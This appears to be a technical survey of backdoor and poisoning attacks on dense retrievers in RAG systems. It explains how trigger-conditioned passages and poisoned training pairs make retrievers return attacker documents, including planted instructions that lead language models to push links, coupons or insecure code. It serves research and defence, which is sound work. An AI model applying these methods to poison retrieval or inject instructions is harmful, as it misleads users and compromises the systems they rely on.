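# Backdoored retrievers and trigger-activated poisoning of retrieval pipelines

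## How retrieval works and where a trigger can enter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection as well as what it learned in training. The collection, or corpus, may hold an encyclopedia, a company's files or pages from the web. A separate model, the retriever, selects a few passages to give the language model along with the question. Search engines and chatbots use RAG partly because an operator can update the corpus without retraining the language model.

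An attacker who can influence which passages the retriever selects can influence the answer. Users would soon notice a retriever that returned bad passages for every query. A quieter attack changes the selection only when a query has a chosen feature, such as a person's name or a grammatical error. Researchers have built such attacks by altering the retriever's weights, or by writing a passage that an unaltered retriever ranks highly only for the chosen queries.

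### One question, from query to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the question of who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage with the answer names the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword search has trouble finding this passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy". A dense retriever avoids the problem with an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. Karpukhin and colleagues trained two encoders, one for questions and one for passages, which produce vectors of 768 numbers.

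Most of the computing happens before anyone asks anything. The operator cuts the documents into passages, runs the passage encoder over each one and stores the vectors in an index. For Karpukhin and colleagues that meant 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words from English Wikipedia. When a question arrives, the query encoder computes one new vector, and the system scores passages by

$$s(q,p) = E_q(q)\cdot E_p(p)$$

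Here $q$ is the query, $p$ a passage, $E_q$ the query encoder and $E_p$ the passage encoder. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher score means a closer match. Some retrievers use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one, and some use a single encoder for both queries and passages. The system keeps the $k$ highest-scoring passages, the "top-k", with $k$ usually between 20 and 100 in Karpukhin and colleagues' work.

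Many systems add a second stage, in which a model called a reranker reads the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the shortlist. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which describes a RAG system for British clinical guidelines, explains that this joint reading judges relevance more finely but takes more computation, so the system applies it only to the top results. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) gives typical numbers of 10 to 50 passages retrieved and 3 to 5 kept. The language model then receives the question and the remaining passages and writes the answer. Because the reranker receives only the passages that the retriever passes on, a passage left out of the first shortlist cannot reach the language model.

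This order of events limits where a trigger can act. The passage vectors are already in the index when the question arrives, so no word in the question can change them. In the first stage, the word can only move the query's vector. (A reranker reads the query afresh, which gives the trigger a second point of entry.) Let $a$ be the attacker's passage and $p^+$ the right one. The difference between their scores is

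$$s(q,a) - s(q,p^+) = E_q(q)\cdot\big(E_p(a) - E_p(p^+)\big)$$

The attacker needs this difference to be negative for ordinary queries and positive for queries that contain the trigger. The attacker can change only the encoders and the text of $a$.

### How training sets the weights

The encoders get their weights from a contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls a query towards its correct passage and pushes it away from others. In the form that Karpukhin and colleagues use, it is

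$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

where $p^+$ is the passage marked as correct, $p_1^-$ to $p_n^-$ are $n$ wrong passages, and $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm. The fraction is close to one when the correct passage far outscores the rest, and the loss is then close to zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower $L$ over many such examples. Many later retrievers divide each score by a constant $\tau$, the temperature. A small $\tau$ magnifies differences between scores.

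Most of the wrong passages come from the same training batch, where each question's correct passage serves as a wrong one for the other questions. Karpukhin and colleagues got their best model by adding one hard negative per question, which is a wrong passage that resembles the right one. They used BM25, a standard keyword ranking method, to find a top result that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer.

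The formula doesn't check whether the passage marked as correct is actually correct. If an attacker pairs a triggered query with an unrelated passage, training makes their vectors more similar, as it would for any other pair. A retriever also doesn't need much training data. Karpukhin and colleagues started from a general pre-trained language model and beat BM25 with only 1,000 training examples.

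### Backdoors, triggers and what counts as success

A backdoor is a behaviour that is trained or edited into a model's weights and appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the feature of the query that activates the attack, and it can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a kind of error. A query that contains the trigger is called triggered, and any other query is called clean.

The idea of a backdoor comes from work on classifiers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel (2013) with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) then trained a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a particular sticker, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. They required such a model to pass the buyer's accuracy test on held-out data but fail on inputs with the attacker's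 secret property. Their backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, where the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) applied the method to text by inserting a fixed sentence into negative film reviews and relabelling them as positive. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time when altered reviews amounted to 1% of the training set. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) applied the attack earlier, to general-purpose text models whose backdoors appear after a user fine-tunes them. For large language models, the absolute number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion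 parameters.

Unlike these classifiers, a retriever has no fixed list of labels. It ranks the passages in its corpus, so the attacker must tie the trigger to a planted passage or an existing document, or use it to push the right passages down the ranking. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) use grammatical errors as the trigger. They expected the contrastive loss to make a backdoor harder to implant because it gives weaker supervision than class labels do, but found to their surprise that even minor errors were enough.

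The attack success rate is the share of triggered queries on which the attacker achieves their aim, which differs between papers. Long and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one of the attacker's passages appears in the top-$k$ results. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) count it as successful if the language model gives the answer the attacker chose. A high rate on one measure does not imply a high rate on the other, since a language model may receive an attacker's passage and still answer correctly. Retrieval rates also depend heavily on $k$. On the Natural Questions dataset, Long and colleagues' backdoored retriever scores 18.9% at top-5 and 46.0% at top-50.

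Clean accuracy is retrieval or answer quality on clean queries. The poisoning rate is the share of training pairs, or of corpus passages, that the attacker supplies, and the two shares can differ widely. Long and colleagues give a corpus poisoning rate of 0.048% in their abstract, but in their main experiments they also poisoned 20% of the training pairs, which requires much more of an attacker.

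### Altered weights or a crafted passage

An attacker can alter the weights by poisoning the training data, fine-tuning the model directly or editing its parameters. Long and colleagues poison the training data and then plant passages in the corpus. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) assume an attacker who supplies a finished checkpoint (a saved set of model weights that others can download and use) but never touches the corpus. Their backdoor can promote a document already in the corpus, so inspecting the corpus would not reveal the attack. They argue that this threat is often more realistic because many organisations index collections that outsiders can copy but not edit, such as official technical documentation.

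Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, leave the retriever unmodified and instead optimise a trigger-conditioned passage, which enters the top-k only when the query contains a chosen name or word. The attacker has to get one document into the corpus and, in the basic version, needs a copy of the retriever's weights. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the effect as mimicking a backdoor without tampering with training.

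Gu and colleagues had already noticed the same difference for images. Other researchers had designed stickers that fooled a clean network, whereas a backdoor let the attacker choose the sticker. In retrieval, an attacker who trains the encoder can use almost any feature it can detect as a trigger, but a trigger-conditioned passage depends on how the trigger already shifts a clean encoder's query vector. Replacing the retriever with a trusted copy removes a backdoor but leaves a crafted passage in place, and deleting the passage does not repair corrupted weights.

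### A worked example in two dimensions

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show both attacks. If the right passage has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and the clean query has (1, 0), the passage scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9.

In the first case, the attacker alters the encoder's weights. The attacker's passage is far from the topic, at (0.1, 0.9), and scores only 0.1 on the clean query. The altered encoder doesn't change the clean query's vector, but it maps the triggered query to (0.2, 1). On the triggered query, the right passage scores 0.28 and the attacker's passage scores 0.92.

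In the second case, the attacker has not changed the retriever's weights. The trigger word's own meaning shifts the query embedding slightly, to (0.9, 0.4). The attacker crafts a passage whose embedding is (0.8, 0.6), close to that of the correct passage but moved in the same direction as the query.

| Case | Query vector | Score of right passage (0.9, 0.1) | Attacker's passage | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
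| Altered weights, clean query | (1, 0) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| Altered weights, triggered query | (0.2, 1) | 0.28 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.92 |
| Honest weights, clean query | (1, 0) | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Honest weights, triggered query | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.85 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

Training with the contrastive loss could produce the first case. Suppose the triggered query starts at (1, 0), the attacker labels (0.1, 0.9) as its correct passage, and the passage that actually answers the query is used as the only incorrect one. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{0.8})$, about 1.17. Moving the query to (0.2, 1) reduces the loss to about 0.42, so ordinary training makes this move simply by lowering the loss.

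The second case constrains the attacker more. The attacker's passage from the first case would fail here because it scores 0.45 against the query (0.9, 0.4), well below 0.85. Even the crafted passage outscores the right one only if the query's second coordinate is more than a fifth of its first, so the trigger must turn the query vector by more than about 11 degrees. The shift to (0.9, 0.4) turns it by 24 degrees.

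Some triggers turn the query vector far less. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a backdoor in the answering language model, not in the retriever, with an emoji as the default trigger. Adding the emoji left the query vectors almost unchanged, with a mean cosine similarity to the originals above 0.998 on three datasets. That corresponds to a turn of under four degrees, too small to retrieve the crafted passage in the example above. Real corpora are more crowded than the example, so even small turns reorder some results, but 80% to 87% of queries kept the same top three documents. An attacker who relies on a clean retriever therefore has to check that the trigger moves the query vector enough to change the results.

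### A formal definition and its limits

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give a formal definition of trigger-based RAG poisoning. The attacker picks a set of trigger tokens $T = \{t_1, \dots, t_m\}$, frequent words tied to the intended topic. If one treats a query $q$ as the set of its tokens, the triggered queries are those that share at least one token with $T$:

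$$Q_T = \{\,q : q \cap T \neq \varnothing\,\}$$

Outside $Q_T$, retrieval and answering proceed as normal. For a query inside it, the attacker inserts a document whose embedding comes as close as possible to the query's:

$$p_a^* = \arg\max_{p_a}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E(p_a), E(q)\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding function, $\mathrm{sim}$ the retriever's similarity measure and $p_a$ the attacker's candidate. Their broader definition of poisoning settles what success means: at least one poisoned document appears among the retrieved ones. What the language model then does with it is a separate matter.

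The definition requires normal behaviour on clean queries, but the maximisation does not enforce it. A passage close to the whole topic could satisfy the formula and still be retrieved for queries without any trigger token. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari and colleagues address this with an objective that rewards similarity to queries with the trigger and penalises similarity to the same queries without it. Membership in $Q_T$ also depends on particular tokens, which excludes the grammatical errors that Long and colleagues use as triggers.

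The definition also excludes altered weights, since Arzanipour and colleagues assume an unmodified retriever. It is easy to extend formally. The extended definition keeps $Q_T$ but uses an altered retriever, which must return the usual passages for queries outside $Q_T$ and the attacker's chosen passages for queries in $Q_T$.

### One known question, or any query at all

Much of the work on poisoned corpora involves no trigger. In the attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker knows the target question in advance and wants the language model to give a particular wrong answer. One part of each planted text gets it retrieved for that question, and the other steers the answer. With five such texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 texts, the model gave the chosen answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever. Knowing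 the question makes retrieval easy, because a text that closely resembles the question lies near it in vector space. However, the attacker needs new texts for each new target question.

An attacker can also alter a retriever's weights to target known questions. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits a small part of a retriever's parameters for a batch of 100 specified prompts. On the MS MARCO collection of search queries, this raised the average number of malicious passages in the top five from 1.87 to 4.84. So a tampered retriever doesn't need a trigger, in the sense of a feature shared by many queries.

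At the opposite extreme, some passages are meant to be retrieved for any query. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) use the retriever's gradients to choose token swaps that raise a passage's average similarity to a large sample of queries. Results varied widely between retrievers. With Contriever, which is trained without labelled pairs, a single passage entered the top 20 for 84.2% of Natural Questions test queries. With a version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, the figure was 0.0% for one passage and 18.8% for fifty. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found the technique weaker against more recent retrievers. Long and colleagues also object that an attack that spoils retrieval for everyone is easy to notice.

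Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, compared attacks of three scopes on nine embedding models. For a single known query, their crafted passage consistently ranked first. For queries about one concept, such as a public figure, passages making up at most 0.0001% of the corpus were enough to reach the top results for most queries. Attacks on arbitrary queries required relatively high poisoning rates.

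Their derivation suggests why. A passage has only one vector, and the best direction for it is the average of the target queries' vectors. Queries about one concept point roughly the same way, so the average lies near all of them; queries about everything do not. A trigger helps an attacker to the extent that it gives otherwise unrelated queries a common direction. (Ben-Tov and Sharif use the word "trigger" for the optimised string inside the passage, not for a feature of the query.)

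| Queries affected | Altered weights | Crafted passages, honest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Questions known in advance | Liu and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
| Any query with the trigger | Long and colleagues; Xu and colleagues, *Backdoor in the Loop* | Chaudhari and colleagues; for one concept, Ben-Tov and Sharif |
| Nearly any query | A plainly broken retriever, which an accuracy test would expose | Zhong and colleagues |

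Defence research has concentrated on attacks that target questions known in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by whether the attack has a fixed target or aims for an aggregate effect, such as steering future queries that the attacker cannot list. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 study aggregate effects, including the extraction of private documents, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such effects.

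## Backdoors planted through a retriever's training data

An attacker who writes some of a retriever's training pairs can teach it a false association. Long and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to link grammatical errors in queries to grammatical errors in passages. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, linked a whole topic to one document containing instructions. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, linked several triggers to several sets of passages in a single training run.

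### How poisoned pairs teach an association

The contrastive loss acts on the query's vector in a simple way. One training step pushes the vector in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_q(q)} = (1-\pi^+)\,\big(E_p(p^+) - \bar n\big)$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the fraction inside the logarithm of the loss. The vector $\bar n$ is an average of the wrong passages' vectors in which higher-scoring passages weigh more. The step therefore pushes the query towards the passage marked as correct and away from its closest competitors, and the push fades as the marked passage pulls ahead and $\pi^+$ approaches one. (Training changes the encoder's weights and not the vector itself, so the actual movement only approximates this.)

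An attacker can add training pairs in which every query contains the trigger and the passage marked relevant is always the same planted document. The queries cover many subjects, and their ordinary words also appear in clean pairs that point to other passages, so those words predict the planted document poorly, while the trigger predicts it perfectly. A weight change that makes the encoder react to the trigger therefore lowers the loss on all the poisoned pairs and barely raises it on the clean ones. After enough training steps, the trigger can make the retriever return the planted document even for queries on subjects the poisoned pairs never covered.

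An attacker can also plant a backdoor with correct training pairs, by putting the same kind of mark in a query and its true passage. Because the mark helps predict the match, the retriever learns to match texts by the mark as well as by meaning. Security researchers call this a clean-label attack because every label is true. Someone who reads the training data will find that each passage answers its question. The attacker has less control than with false pairs, because marked queries retrieve marked passages in general and the attacker can't choose which one ranks first.

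### Errors in both the query and the passage

Long and colleagues used the clean-label method. They took their errors from about 59,800 sentences in student essays, in which annotators had marked 27 types of mistake, such as a missing article or a wrong verb form. From these they built a table of 1,037 substitutions and gave each one a probability based on how often the students had made that mistake. They introduced errors into both the question and the correct passage in 20% of the training pairs.

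The second half of the attack takes place in the corpus. Long and colleagues randomly picked 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages, added errors to them in the same way, and treated them as the attacker's content. Their backdoored retriever, BaD-DPR, otherwise followed the design and settings of Karpukhin and colleagues. Training paired each query with 127 negative passages from its batch and 128 hard negatives found by BM25.

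The table gives the share of queries for which at least one of the 10,000 passages reached the top results of the backdoored retriever.

| Dataset | Clean queries, top 5 | Triggered queries, top 5 | Triggered queries, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.53% | 18.92% | 46.04% |
| WebQuestions | 0.30% | 12.50% | 35.29% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.43% | 8.79% | 31.12% |
| TriviaQA | 0.79% | 41.89% | 73.49% |
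| SQuAD | 1.46% | 52.22% | 74.02% |

If the retriever picked at random, one of the 10,000 passages would reach the top five for about 0.24% of queries. With the trigger, one did so for 52.22% of SQuAD queries. The clean retriever found the right passage in its top five less often, for 33.48% of SQuAD questions.

Success varied widely between datasets and rose with the size of the training set, from about 1,100 questions for CuratedTREC to 70,100 for SQuAD. The number of poisoned pairs may therefore matter as well as their share, but this is uncertain because there are only five datasets and they also differ in other ways. Long and colleagues tested the effect of the share on WebQuestions by poisoning from 5% to 50% of the training pairs. Success generally rose with the share, except between 15% and 30%. It peaked at 50%, but they thought a victim would easily notice that much poisoning.

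Long and colleagues did not report how often the clean version of this retriever returns the planted passages for queries with errors. It would return some of them, because texts with similar mistakes share unusual wording. Their smaller test on Contriever does include this comparison. For triggered queries, the clean Contriever returned a planted passage in the top 25 for 8.86% of queries, and the backdoored one did so for 35.54%. So about a quarter of the measured success on Contriever would have occurred without the backdoor.

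The attacker's text doesn't have to resemble the rest of the corpus. In a reduced corpus of 210,000 passages, Long and colleagues replaced the planted Wikipedia passages with 100 film reviews that contained errors. Top-25 success rose slightly, from 11.76% to 14.47%. This would be expected if the retriever had learned to match errors with errors, regardless of topic.

### Why hard negatives help the attacker

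Long and colleagues found that hard negatives, which make a retriever more accurate, also strengthen the backdoor. They trained the retriever on WebQuestions with different mixtures of wrong passages and kept the rest of the attack the same.

| Wrong passages for each query | Triggered, top 5 | Triggered, top 50 | Clean, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 3.45% | 14.71% | 0.10% |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 8.42% | 25.69% | 1.03% |
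| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 10.33% | 32.92% | 0.25% |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 12.50% | 35.29% | 0.30% |
| 63 in-batch with poisoned ones removed, 64 hard | 50.10% | 72.69% | 7.19% |
| 128 hard | 59.94% | 82.73% | 14.47% |

Their explanation is that grammatical errors distinguish a poisoned query's correct passage only from wrong passages that lack such errors. In a batch of 128 pairs with a 20% poisoning rate, about 25 of the 127 in-batch wrong passages also have errors, so errors don't separate the correct passage from those 25. The hard negatives come from a corpus that is almost entirely clean, so errors do separate the correct passage from them.

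The formula for the push makes this more precise. Suppose that passages with errors share a component of size $c$ along some direction in vector space and that clean passages have none of it. Let $f$ be the weighted share of ungrammatical passages in the average $\bar n$. Along the error direction, a training step then pushes a poisoned query by

$$(1-\pi^+)\,c\,(1-f)$$

When all the wrong passages are in-batch, $f$ starts at about 0.2. As the query vector moves in the error direction, the ungrammatical wrong passages score higher and get more weight in the average. This raises $f$ and weakens the push, so the association limits its own growth. When the wrong passages are all clean hard negatives, $f$ stays at zero, so the push doesn't weaken in this way.

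Long and colleagues tested the explanation by removing only the poisoned passages from the set of wrong answers. With 63 in-batch passages and 64 hard negatives, top-50 success rose from 32.92% to 72.69%, most of the way to the result for hard negatives alone. The test is fairly convincing because removing perhaps a dozen passages from a set of 127 should make little difference unless those passages had been suppressing the association.

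It doesn't account for the whole effect, because with only in-batch passages, the same removal raised top-50 success from 14.71% to just 25.69%. Hard negatives must also help the attacker in some other way. A plausible reason is that random wrong passages are about other subjects, so the subject alone soon identifies the correct passage, $\pi^+$ approaches one and the push fades. Hard negatives are about the same subject as the query, so the match stays difficult and the errors remain useful for longer.

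Training with hard negatives alone gave the highest success rate, but it also put a planted passage in the top five for 14.47% of clean queries, compared with 0.30% for the larger mixture. This difference may follow from the same formula. When a clean query is trained with ungrammatical passages as wrong answers, it is pushed away from the error direction, which doesn't happen when all the hard negatives are clean. Long and colleagues concluded that the mixture suits an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

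The victim chooses the mixture of wrong passages and usually combines both kinds, so the 82.73% figure comes from an unusual training set-up. The relevant comparison for most developers is between in-batch passages alone, with 14.71% top-50 success, and the larger mixture that adds hard negatives, with 35.29%.

### One topic tied to one document

In Clop and Teglia's method, the attacker gives the victim a fine-tuning dataset and a corpus that contains one planted document. Most pairs in the dataset are legitimate, but some falsely match queries about a chosen topic with the planted document. The document contains instructions for the language model, so the attack is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as source material for an answer.

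Fine-tuning changed only the query encoder of GTE-large-en-v1.5, a general-purpose embedding model. Because the document encoder was frozen, the planted document's vector stayed fixed, and fine-tuning could only move queries about the topic towards it. This is the first case in the previous section's worked example.

The attack had two versions. The language model was supposed to invite the user to click on a link when asked about Alzheimer's disease, and to advertise a food delivery service with a coupon code when asked about nutrition. Clop and Teglia tried both on NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents, and on HotpotQA's collection of more than five million documents.

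They compared the backdoor with plain corpus poisoning, which does not modify the retriever. For the corpus poisoning attack, they had ChatGPT write passages about the topic, added the instructions to them, and planted a small set of these passages in the corpus. The table shows how often the retriever returned a planted document for queries about the topic.

| Topic and corpus | Corpus poisoning, k=1 | Corpus poisoning, k=20 | Backdoor, k=1 |
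|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 17% | 91% | 99% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14% | 46% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6% | 44% | 98% |

Queries about Alzheimer's disease nearly always contain its name, so a passage about the disease is reasonably close to all of them. Nutrition queries share no such word, and one passage can't be close to questions about vitamins, diets and salt all at once. The backdoor worked about equally well on both topics because it moves the queries closer to each other. It is most useful to an attacker who wants to target a broad topic or get a passage ranked first in the results.

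The end-to-end results also depend on the language model. Clop and Teglia tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. With the backdoored retriever, Llama-3 and Mistral followed the planted instructions for 91% to 100% of triggered queries, whatever the number of retrieved documents. Vicuna often ignored the instructions. On NFCorpus, the rate at which it followed them for the Alzheimer's version fell from 75% with three retrieved documents to 17% with ten, apparently because the additional genuine text diluted the instruction. The retriever ranked the planted document first every time.

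Plain corpus poisoning had success rates of between 15% and 44% on nutrition across the three models. It did much better on Alzheimer's disease, where it sometimes matched the backdoor. With ten documents from NFCorpus, Llama-3 followed the injected instructions in 95% of cases under either attack, while Vicuna followed them in 19% of cases under corpus poisoning and 17% under the backdoor. Clop and Teglia accept that corpus poisoning may be enough for a narrow subject.

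The end-to-end gap doesn't measure the retriever's contribution alone, because the planted texts also differed. The backdoored retriever was trained to return its planted document, so that document contained only instructions, in more forceful wording. The corpus-poisoning passages also needed text on the topic in order to be retrieved. Clop and Teglia also tested an instruction at each of ten positions among the retrieved documents, and the models followed it less often the further down it appeared. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates describe systems of that period.

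### Several triggers trained together

In Cheng and colleagues' work, the attacker trains the retriever and publishes it with its document collection for others to attach to a language model, which remains unchanged. The attacker aims to plant several backdoors in the same retriever, each with its own false answer. For factual questions, Cheng and colleagues gave each question word its own false answer, so a triggered "who" question leads to passages that name one particular person, a "where" question to one country, and a "when" question to one year. The triggers were either rare strings of letters, which the attacker types, or common opening phrases, which an innocent user might type.

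They built the poisoned data in several steps:

1. They selected a small share of the training questions at random and added a trigger to each.
2. GPT-4 wrote five short passages for each question, all in support of the false answer.
3. GPT-4 also reduced the false claim to a subject, a relation and an object, which served as an additional correct match in training.
4. They added the new texts to the document collection and trained the retriever on clean and poisoned questions together.

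These pairs are less strange than Clop and Teglia's. The passages address the question and differ from genuine ones only in their answer, so the trigger doesn't have to move the query's embedding as far.

For a triggered query $q$ with $M$ planted passages $a_1$ to $a_M$, the loss is the usual contrastive one, averaged over the planted passages:

$$L_p(q) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s(q,a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s(q,k_j)/\tau}}$$

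The $k_j$ are the passages in competition, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The joint objective adds the losses for all the tasks:

$$R(\theta) = R_c(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{|T|} R_p^i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the retriever's weights, $R_c$ is the total loss on clean queries, $R_p^i$ is the total loss on queries with trigger $i$, and $|T|$ is the number of triggers. The first term preserves ordinary retrieval, and the other terms train the retriever to respond to the triggers.

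For Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues used 1,200 poisoned queries alongside 58,293 clean ones, so 2.0% of the training data was poisoned. They planted 6,000 passages in a collection of about 5.2 million, or roughly 0.12%. For the other question datasets, between 2.7% and 6.2% of the training data was poisoned.

An attack on a triggered question counted as successful if the language model's answer contained the attacker's target. Across four question datasets and four language models with about seven billion parameters, rare strings succeeded on 64% to 90% of questions and the common phrases on 61% to 90%. With a clean retriever, the same models gave the target answer to between 1% and 10% of questions, except for ChatGLM on Natural Questions. It gave the target answer to 57% of those questions without an attack, which makes its 83.5% under attack hard to interpret. The attack could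 also steer the classification of film reviews and news articles, with success rates between 77% and nearly 100% for rare strings.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to use the retrieved passages to make language models comply with harmful requests. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated between 29% and 92% of the responses as harmful when the attacker's triggers were present. The researchers poisoned half of the training queries for that experiment, so the results provide little evidence of what an attacker could do by supplying only a small share.

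### What supports the claim of orthogonality

Cheng and colleagues describe their optimisation as orthogonal, by which they mean that the backdoors don't interfere with one another. In optimisation, this would normally mean that the gradients of any two tasks are at right angles:

$$\nabla R_p^i(\theta)\cdot\nabla R_p^j(\theta) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

If the gradients for the two backdoors were orthogonal, a small step that improves one backdoor would leave the other unchanged. The joint objective is a plain sum that doesn't enforce this, and the published algorithm has no step that makes the gradients orthogonal. Cheng and colleagues list orthogonal gradients as future work.

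The proof in their appendix has several gaps. It starts from the fact that queries for different backdoors have zero covariance because the attacker generates them independently. This follows from the sampling alone, so it would hold equally for two backdoors with the same trigger, whatever the retriever learned. The proof then analyses an update rule that follows only the part of each gradient perpendicular to the others, which the algorithm doesn't do. The proof also assumes that each task's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate local minima, and a neural network's loss generally isn't.

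The proof also requires the learning rates to sum to infinity over training. Cheng and colleagues use a schedule that rises to a peak and falls to zero after $N$ steps, so the rates sum to about $N/2$ times the peak rate, which is finite.

The other evidence is a set of plots, which Cheng and colleagues made by reducing the vectors to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. In the plots, the queries for each trigger form a separate cluster, away from the clean queries. Separate clusters do not establish right angles, because any backdoor that sends different triggers to different passages would produce such clusters. The perpendicular axes are not evidence either, since the axes of such a plot are always perpendicular.

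The paper's own transfer test is evidence against complete independence, because a trigger trained for one backdoor could also activate others, as could some triggers that were new to the retriever. This would be surprising if each link occupied a separate part of the model. A direct test of independence would measure the angles between gradients during training, or compare each backdoor trained alone with the same backdoor trained jointly. Whether or not the orthogonality claim holds, the experiments show that one retriever can hold several working backdoors.

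### Later tests on other systems

*DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) re-ran TrojanRAG on Natural Questions as a baseline for its own attack. The paper studies language models prompted to check retrieved text or to use their own knowledge. The TrojanRAG retriever fetched all the misleading passages it targeted, but the language model gave the false answer to only 41% or 42% of the questions. The rate reached 65% in the most successful variant, where the retriever instead fetched an instruction meant to stop the model from checking. Cheng and colleagues had reported 76.5% to 90% on the same dataset. Since retrieval was perfect in the re-run, the gap probably comes from the language model and its prompt.

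Dai and colleagues also tied a single trigger to both misleading passages and instructions. The retriever then returned all the misleading passages and none of the instructions. The researchers suggest that training favoured the passages because they already resembled the question. The result shows that two targets can compete when they share a trigger, but it doesn't contradict the original claim, which concerned separate triggers. The re-run also made ordinary retrieval noticeably worse on two other datasets.

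Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, applied the idea of marking both the query and the retrieved text to code. A programmer asks for a function in plain language, and the retriever finds code snippets for the language model to imitate. The trigger is a common word in the request, such as "file", and training links it to a particular identifier (the name of a variable or function) in the code. The attacker then plants insecure snippets that contain the identifier.

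An earlier attack called BadCode placed the identifier near a word with a similar meaning and got an insecure snippet into the top five in only about 1% of cases. Li and colleagues argue that meaning could still account for those matches, so the retriever formed only a weak link with the identifier. They replaced the least related word instead. With planted snippets equal to 0.05% of the collection, top-5 success reached 51.29% when the attacker knew the collection's contents, and it was similar when the attacker had only public data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek then wrote insecure code in more than 40% of targeted cases. The hard-negative result of Long and colleagues also fits the pattern that the false association becomes stronger when meaning explains less of the match.

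In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues backdoored two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, without planting any passages. They fine-tuned them on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones (9.1% of the total). In one version, the poisoned examples paired triggered queries with an existing article about Pavia Cathedral. The system they tested can search several times before it answers. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article appeared in the top three results of every search. It appeared there at least once for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions.

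In another version, the passage marked as correct was one that the original retriever had ranked near the bottom. Questions containing the trigger then scored 18.8 to 30.9 points lower than clean questions on F1, which measures the overlap between the system's answer and the right one. These experiments confirm that false pairs work on retrievers other than those in the 2024 studies. But E5 and Contriever both date from 2022, so we can infer little from the results about the larger embedding models released since.

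### What the attacker has to control

The attacks differ most in who runs the training and whether the attacker must also add text to the corpus.

| Attack | Who trains the retriever | Poisoned training data | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Victim | 20% of pairs | 10,000 of 21 million passages |
| Clop and Teglia | Victim | False pairs in a supplied dataset | One document |
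| Cheng and colleagues | Attacker | 2.0% to 6.2% of queries, for factual questions | 900 to 9,000 passages |
| Li and colleagues | Attacker | Marked pairs of requests and code | Snippets equal to 0.05% of the collection |
| Xu and colleagues | Attacker | 9.1% of examples | None |

An attacker who only supplies data must accept the victim's training choices. In the experiments on WebQuestions, top-50 success ranged from 14.71% to 82.73% depending only on those choices. An attacker who runs the training can pick the wrong passages used in it, decide how heavily the poisoned examples count, and test the model before releasing it. The hard part is then persuading someone to use the model.

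Most of the attacks also require the attacker to plant text in the victim's corpus. Clop and Teglia criticised the grammar-error attack because it requires the attacker to edit the corpus after the victim deploys the retriever. Their own attack avoids this later edit only because the victim accepts the poisoned document together with the fine-tuning data. Planting text is easy if the corpus comes from public websites, as Li and colleagues point out for code.

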